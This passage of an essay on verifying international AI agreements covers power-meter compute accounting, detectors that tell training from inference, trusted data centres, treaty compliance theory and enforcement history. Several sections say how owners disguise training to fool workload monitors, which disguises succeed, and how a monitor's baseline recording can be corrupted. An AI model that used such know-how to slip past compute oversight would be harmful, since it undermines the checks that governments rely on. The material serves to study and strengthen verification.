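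The amount of unexplained work depends heavily on how fast the verifier assumes the chips are. If they are 10% faster than assumed, the unexplained work more than doubles, to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they are 10% slower, the declared jobs appear to have needed more computing than the data centre could provide. Baker and colleagues list estimating this speed as an unsolved problem.

A power meter might supply a separate estimate, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how precise it could be. Operations do not all use the same amount of energy. The cost depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. On an NVIDIA A100, operations in one common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. The verifier has to accept a reading at the top of that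 range as honest, so if the declared work actually cost less, the owner has energy left over for something else. The most hidden work that this energy could pay for is

(declared operations × range of honest cost + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation,

where the overhead is the power the chip uses when it is not computing. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

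The table gives this limit as a share of the machine's peak capacity. In each row, the verifier knows everything from the rows above and something more.

| What the verifier knows besides the power reading | Hidden work that remains possible, at worst |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
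| That the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a theoretical maximum, but in an experiment Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of a machine's capacity. The second row also assumes that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that independently is ready for use. Without such a check, re-running leaves the limit at about 1.

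All the measurements come from one type of chip, and the problem of extending the calculation to a whole data centre is unsolved. But as a rough guide, even the figure in the last row would not be enough to settle the example above. If those chips have a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 0.059 of the peak is almost twice the 8% gap. A power meter alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computing took place.

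### Telling training from inference

Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. A chip repeatedly updates the model's weights during training but not during inference, and each update leaves a trace in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

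Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for traces of weight updates raised this to at least 98%.

The chip's own sensors record similar information, but the owner's software reads them and could falsify the figures. Even with unfalsified readings, the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) was about 98% accurate overall but detected only 43% of the training in its hardest test.

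A classifier of this kind may fail against a new disguise. Scher and Thiergart suggested that the verifier instead record what permitted work looks like on the owner's chips and investigate anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

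The first recording is the weak point. If the owner runs training while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor may later treat training as normal and fail to flag it. Kimpson did not test the detector against an owner who studies it and then adjusts the disguise.

An agreement is more likely to require a power meter on a server rack or a whole building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. The chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging results, all in step, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. The strongest version of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations,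 but the method still detected at least 87% of the runs over a whole day.

In small experiments, training with that disguise also took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. A cheat would need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time, which makes the violation easier to find by other means. But Kimpson and colleagues have tested the detection method only on simulated power data, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

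### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme with two main parts. The first is narrow-purpose verification hardware, which states would design and install in each data centre to collect evidence of what the chips are doing. The second is a separate data centre, possibly on neutral territory, whose hardware and software all parties have verified. Like the sealed room in Cankaya's proposal, it would let one state run an agreed check on another's sensitive data and receive only the result.

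Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions would hold even if verification became harder. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would bring small data centres under the rules too. They also assumed that better algorithms may rapidly increase what anyone can do with a given amount of compute. Finally, they assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification should be easier.

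Even on these assumptions, they forecast in July 2025 that five years of serious effort, counted from whenever it starts, could make rules on data centres verifiable. The scheme doesn't depend on any speculative invention, but somebody has to design the equipment, build it and install it everywhere the rules apply.

The 2026 tests support part of this forecast, because exact re-running removes one of the main technical obstacles to checking inference. Nobody has an equally good method for checking training, and the power-meter results suggest that compute accounting will need to combine several kinds of measurement.

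### Pilots and diplomacy

Some of the equipment is now being built. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is operating a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This matters because in most tests so far, the people who designed the detectors also chose the disguises used against them.

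On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo presents verification technology as a way for the United States and China to pace that development without having to trust each other.

An agreement to hold talks on AI safety was among the main results of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies access and verification as two concerns that could disrupt the talks, since the United States and China are also competing over AI hardware and military uses.

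In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the two countries might verify. They examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. Roughly, inspections are oversight, matching hashes are proof, and taps and meters are infrastructure. The researchers note that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Neither government has adopted the proposal.

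### Objections and replies

Rivals may not trust the chips on which verification depends. A manufacturer could build a hidden function into a chip that ordinary inspection would miss and no software update could repair. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues propose avoiding any processor that both sides have to trust. Each side uses its own computers, and a glass splitter with no electronics gives both the same light signal from the fibre, so each can check what the other's device is sending. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use the choice of numbers to send a message. This deals with the supplier problem for the gateway, but the whole building must still be guarded against other channels.

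Inspection equipment could also be used to steal the secrets that pass through it. A company's model weights may be very valuable, and a rival state would want them. In Cankaya's proposal, the verifier's computer handles every answer that leaves the data centre, but the owner can check everything that computer sends out. This protects secrets better than Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections allows for, because a hash or a verdict reveals much less than a visit to a military base. But the protection depends on how well the room is sealed, and no one has yet tested a full system against an intelligence service.

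A third worry is that the system could give too much power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power and hold back innovation. They would limit verification to very large amounts of compute. Where the equipment could also enforce a rule, for instance by disabling chips, they would require approval from several parties. The limit on size may not last, because if developers can train capable models in small data centres, as Harack and colleagues assume, the rules would have to cover those too, and many more people would come under supervision.

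Finally, states might verify a rule perfectly and still fail to prevent dangerous AI development. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model used fewer than a set number of operations does not prove it is safe. Scher and Thiergart chose training-compute thresholds only as a stand-in. They would prefer agreements that restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), but they think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough. Such thresholds also do not count the computing that reasoning models do while answering, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

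Defenders reply that verification can go beyond counting operations. Once auditors can establish which model a developer is running, they can test what it can do. MIRI suggests running agreed tests in a protected part of the chip and confirming that the tested model is the one the developer trained or released, so that nobody can substitute a weaker one. But a determined state may be able to defeat the protections on existing chips, and the tests are immature. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

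## The view that voluntary commitments work without verification

Inspection equipment for data centres is still at the pilot stage, and inspectors have no good way to check the software in weapons. Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that governments can gain from making promises in the meantime. By making a public promise, a government shows its own officials what to do and other governments what to expect, which may change behaviour even if nobody checks. They draw on older research into why states keep agreements that nobody enforces.

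### Why states might comply without punishment

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, share this outlook but point out that nobody has produced evidence for it. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait while respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score such a record. The opposite claim, that states break their commitments whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and give reasons for finding this plausible.

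Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so once a treaty exists they follow it by default, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them, because so many interests shape the text. For example, nine other government bodies cleared the US State Department's position on the 1985 ozone convention. Finally, breaking a promise does more damage than doing the same thing without having promised. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would probably have responded with a military or political move, whereas building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship between the two countries.

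Chayes and Chayes think that states that fall short of their commitments are seldom cheating deliberately. Often the text is ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country, and lawyers could argue over whether Soviet radars 400 kilometres from the border qualified. Some governments lack the means to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it restricted, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Even rich states struggle to control private firms. Iraq's nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Other shortfalls are delays, because an industry can take years to change.

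If this diagnosis is right, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and regular discussion. Political scientists call this the managerial theory of compliance. Chayes and Chayes think treaties can survive about as much deviance as the police tolerate on American interstate highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. Their best example is a radar that the Soviet Union built in breach of the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years and linked the dispute to future agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

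Defenders of unverified promises have to extend the theory well beyond this example, because the radar was a very large structure that the United States could see. Chayes and Chayes were also writing mainly about binding treaties, and in other work they argued that a high probability of discovery deters violations even without sanctions. They thought states could often do without punishment, but it doesn't follow that states can do without information about compliance.

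### Why states choose soft law

Lawyers call promises and rules that are not legally binding "soft law". *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) places them on a spectrum between treaties and mere political statements. For example, the United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 nuclear weapons treaty, but for several years it and the Soviet Union each followed the treaty's rules on condition that the other did too.

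Parties sometimes negotiate a text at length and then declare that it binds nobody. The simplest explanation is that some agreements need no enforcement. For example, if all parties want to use the same radio signal and only need to agree on which one, a published list is enough.

Guzman and Meyer's second explanation is that when a state is punished for breaking a treaty, through lost reputation or retaliation, no one gains what it loses. Suppose replacing a weaker promise with a binding treaty would reduce the chance of a violation from 30% to 20%, but would raise the loss from the resulting quarrel from 2 units to 10. The expected loss from quarrels would rise from 0.6 to 2.0, an increase of 1.4. Since the treaty prevents one violation in ten cases, it is worthwhile only if each violation does more than 14 units of harm. Below that figure, both sides are better off with the weaker promise,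 even though they will break it more often.

Soft law is also easier to revise, which helps when governments don't know whether today's rule will make sense in a few years. It intrudes less on sovereignty, and governments that disagree can more easily sign the same text. They can soften an agreement by making it non-binding, wording it vaguely, or giving no court or agency the power to interpret it.

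Defenders of voluntary commitments expect them to work in several ways. They supply shared definitions, so that later accusations can refer to an agreed standard. They put a government's reputation at stake, though less than a treaty would. They also give citizens a promise to hold their own government to. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which covered human rights in Eastern Europe, was not legally binding, yet Chayes and Chayes count such texts among the catalysts of the revolutions there in the 1980s. A commitment to talk can create a channel that officials use in a crisis. A loose agreement can also lead to a stricter one. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy, but two years later the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

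Soft law does not always lead to hard law. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other. A government that opposes a treaty can offer voluntary norms in its place, as the United States did in the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

### Promising what one would have done anyway

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states mostly comply with their agreements and that punishment is rare. But they argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary, because states choose which promises to make and can pick ones they would keep anyway.

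Judging agreements only by the number of violations can favour one that changes nothing over one that leads to large cuts. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and plans to scrap 20 of them because they are worn out. It promises to keep no more than 85. A year later it has 80, so it has complied fully, but the promise has changed nothing. A neighbour with the same missiles and the same plan promises to go down to 40 and stops at 55. It has broken its promise, but it has scrapped 25 more missiles than it would have otherwise.

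Downs and colleagues make the same point with the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about the same number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. In international agreements, the equivalent of a piece's difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, or how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

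In their model, deeper agreements need more punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. If two countries start with tariffs of 100%, an agreement to cut them by 5% holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Arms control history offers some support. Both sides observed SALT II without ratifying it, but it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and all the parties broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Downs and colleagues cite research by Robert Kaufman, which found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little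 about those it knew of or suspected. States had thought such treaties needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a fleet, but they were evidently able to conceal how large individual ships were.

The objection has a weakness, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues also concede that the missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War look deep and had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the agreements. That may be true, but a critic who can always change the assumption about what states would have done anyway can explain away any success. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone measured behaviour before and after the promise.

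### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone who did. The pledge did not cover other spying, so whether a break-in violated it depended on what the hackers took and who would use it. Like much misuse of AI, the forbidden hacking was hidden and resembled hacking that the pledge allowed. There were no inspectors, although by December the two sides had agreed on joint exercises and on guidelines for requesting help with cybercrime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

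Private security firms could see part of what followed because they guard the networks that hackers attack. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye examined 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that these groups broke into networks 262 times from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 times at US companies. The monthly number of break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful by mid-2016. Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge.

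The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, which makes it harder to credit the promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Xi was also centralising the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in the weeks before the summit it was openly preparing sanctions. FireEye's Kevin Mandia thought all of these had contributed, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

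The best evidence for the pledge itself is narrower. A FireEye analyst wrote in Lawfare that hacking of Western companies engaged in genetic research fell dramatically after the agreement, but admitted that the firm might have missed something or that the hackers might have become stealthier. The hackers may also have moved elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security firm Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016. In June 2016, an American official said the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

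Any restraint did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies around the world and accused them of working with China's Ministry of State Security. The indictment dated their activity from about 2006 to 2018, which would mean some of the theft continued throughout the pledge. American officials said this broke China's commitment, and China denied the charges.

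The pledge changed what governments said more than what they did. Within two months China had signed a similar deal with Britain, and the G20 countries had accepted the same norm. When American officials accused China in 2018, they could cite a rule China had publicly endorsed. But the fall in hacking coincided with a threat of sanctions, so the episode cannot show that a promise alone would have reduced hacking.

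### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In one collision in the Sea of Japan, an American destroyer was trying to keep Soviet ships away from an aircraft carrier (Pedrozo 2012). The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. They agreed to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, use standard signals, and stop simulating attacks or shining searchlights at each other's bridges. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances, but the United States insisted on general rules of conduct. Because this was a formal agreement between governments, it is a better test of whether states need inspectors than of whether they need binding law.

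Officers from both navies normally meet once a year to go through each other's complaints. In the spring of 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around a single American ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme, while the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had changed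 some of their own procedures in return.

Incidents continued under the agreement. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, according to Bogart's review. Russian jets made several dangerously close passes in 2016 and 2017. Zhang argues that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation. But the two navies were still holding the review in May 2021, in Moscow, almost half a century after they signed.

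The agreement lasted partly because both sides feared that an accident between heavily armed ships could start a war, so neither gained much by cheating. It was also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it didn't limit the size of the fleets or where they could go. It needed no inspectors because the victim of a violation saw it immediately and often had a camera. As in the repeated game described earlier, a captain who harassed a ship one day could expect the same treatment the next.

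Few of these conditions hold for hidden uses of AI. Even at sea, the model has been hard to transfer. The United States and China borrowed many of its provisions for a maritime agreement in 1998, but UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* argues that most Chinese harassment comes from law enforcement and civilian vessels, which a deal between navies does not cover. An AI agreement between governments could similarly fail to cover harm caused by private developers or users.

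### What to expect from promises on AI

Promises about AI should work best where both sides fear the same accident and can recognise it when it happens. A channel for reporting AI incidents between Washington and Beijing meets both conditions, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recommends building such channels while keeping expectations low. Company pledges are harder to defend against the objection that signatories promise only what they would have done anyway. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues could not establish whether the pledges had changed what the signatories did.

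If the defenders are right, governments should, over years, converge on common definitions, keep meeting when relations are bad, and copy voluntary wording into binding rules. But both the hacking pledge and the naval treaty suggest that an unverified promise will do very little to restrain a government or company that expects a large advantage from secretly breaking it. If a state gave up such an advantage with no threat of sanctions and no reason other than its promise, that would be strong evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

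## The view that agreements hold only if violators can be made to pay

Several governments have kept forbidden weapons after the rest of the world found out about them. Some strategists conclude that the response to a violation matters more than the means of detecting it. The best-known statement of this view is "After Detection—What?", a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article by Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When it appeared, American officials were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban. Iklé pointed out that a government that expected to be discovered might still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

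### What makes cheating unprofitable

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined what a detected violator might face. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might respond politically. It might also take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further and punish the violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts that Iklé expected little from the milder responses because the public forgets quickly, the injured country may have other policies it does not want to endanger, and sanctions frighten cautious governments more than adventurous ones.

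Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent too. Suppose two states agree to stop training larger AI models and one secretly continues. If the other finds out and resumes training, the cheat is no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and it keeps any lead it has gained. Iklé summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter such a state, the others must be ready to leave it worse off than it would have been without an agreement. For Iklé, that meant accepting the cost of a military build-up and the risk of a more intense arms race.

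The repeated game described earlier assumed that the other side always responds once it notices cheating. A simple calculation shows what happens if it may not. Let p be the probability that others detect a violation, r the probability that they respond if they do, G the violator's gain if nobody responds, and L its loss if somebody does. Cheating does not pay when

p × r × L > (1 − p × r) × G.

An agreement with worse inspectors can deter violations better if the violations they catch are more likely to draw a response. If every violation is detected but only one in five draws a response, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter violations. If inspectors catch only half of all violations but four in five of those draw a response, a penalty of one and a half times the gain is enough.

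### Who can impose which penalty

Fines, such as those in the EU's AI Act, fall on companies. The most obvious way to punish a state is to stop selling it AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI points out that only a few firms would have to cooperate. They are mainly the toolmaker ASML, the chipmaker TSMC, NVIDIA (which designs most AI chips), and the two or three companies that dominate the fast memory these chips need. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the memory makers' home countries could therefore impose this penalty together. China could not do the same to them, but it refines most of the world's rare earth metals and could withhold those.

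A chip embargo takes time to have much effect, because the chips a state already owns keep working. Suppose a state has a million chips and adds 500,000 a year, of which it imports 400,000. A year after an embargo begins, it has 1.1 million chips instead of 1.5 million, a shortfall of 27%. If it had imported only 100,000 of the new chips, the shortfall would be 7%. An embargo also gives its target a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make later embargoes less effective. China already has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, as MIRI acknowledges. American export controls also already withhold many advanced chips from China, so the United States has fewer left that it could threaten to cut off.

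Economic sanctions work best when many countries join in. The UN Security Council can make them binding on everyone, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. Other governments may also see little reason to take part. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members had shown little in Iraq's. Third countries might be just as indifferent to an AI violation that only gave one great power a lead over another. They would have more reason to act if they thought the violator could lose control of its AI.

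Members can also exclude a violator from benefits they share. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars its members from selling certain useful chemicals to states outside it. For AI, the benefit might be access to a jointly owned data centre. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing what they share. But exclusion does little harm to a state that is ahead of the others or can download an open-weight model nearly as good as the shared one.

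If one party violates an agreement, any other can stop complying too, but it may not want to. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, and Roberts thought Russian cheating would not lead it to rebuild its arsenal. A government that had stopped training larger models because it thought them dangerous would be in the same position.

The remaining ways to punish a violator are sabotage and force. Only a few states could destroy or disable a well-defended data centre abroad, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons.

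### What happened to states that cheated

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The first public sign was an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1980, the United States accused the Soviet government of violating the convention, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Much better evidence came in 1989, when the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

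Nobody imposed a serious penalty. Members could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States set up a joint process to restore compliance, but Roberts reported in 2001 that doubts remained. The United States had damaged its credibility in the 1980s by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, on evidence that failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this made it harder to build coalitions against later violators.

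Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to attack. By mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This is probably the best evidence here that a threat of force can produce compliance. But inspectors soon found that someone was using chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within days. That autumn, a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectors blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. After another attack in 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed more sites. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

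The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was harder to settle because the evidence was secret. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It said the tests had begun in the late 2000s, but Russia denied the accusation. In 2018 American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests of each kind, but by combining them Russia developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia kept the missile after the United States left the treaty in 2019, and the United States was then free to build its own.

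North Korea let nuclear inspectors in under the NPT in 1992, and within months their samples showed that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for aid. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with an important part in that decision. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

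In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a hidden uranium enrichment plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, and UN sanctions followed in 2006. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then exceeded the limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Sanctions had helped produce the 2015 agreement, but a government will not concede much to end sanctions if it expects them to return anyway. The bombing also left Israel and the United States with much less information about Iran's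 nuclear program.

Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. The severity of the response also depended more on the violator's strength than on the offence. The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for a vast programme, while foreign forces bombed Syria and Iran. The same pattern would weaken enforcement of an AI agreement whose most likely violators are great powers.

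But we can't tell from a list of known violators how many other governments complied because they feared penalties. Roberts notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé's article, and that many states complied with them. Great powers also sometimes give way without sanctions, as the Soviet Union did when it agreed to eliminate its radar at Krasnoyarsk after years of complaints.

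### Leaving with notice

A state that leaves an agreement lawfully does not face penalties for violating it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines lets members withdraw on six months' notice. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They broke no rule and faced no formal penalty. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. It announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

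These countries left the treaty because a dangerous neighbour was outside it. None of them complained that another member was cheating, and better verification would not have kept them in. An AI agreement that left out a capable state could lose members for the same reason.

### A treaty with strikes written in

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty meant to avoid several of these failures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping states from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which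 cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable.

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI work, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI facilities.

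A member may take such action against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that that state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate.

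The draft needs short deadlines because it lets states keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours, long before its first reply was due. But the limit is deliberately low, and a run a thousand times larger would take about 290 days, which leaves time for a response. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run that had taken 290 days would take just over a day. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

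The great powers could exempt themselves, because the Council acts only by consensus and the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of the two run its own verification effort, with full access to whatever the treaty's technical body learns. A member can also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but a great power could presumably block a finding against itself. Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore depend on each side's fear of what the other might do.

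Escalation is therefore the more serious problem. A state whose data centre has been bombed may not accept that the attack was a measured response, whatever it promised when it signed the treaty, and a state outside the treaty has promised nothing. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run comes close to one. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that an explicit threat deters better and is harder to abuse than an unstated one. MIRI adds that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it.

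This reply is convincing only for leaders who hold that belief, and they are the least likely to cheat. The threat has to deter a government that thinks superintelligence would be safe in its own hands, and such a government may doubt that others would risk a war over it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

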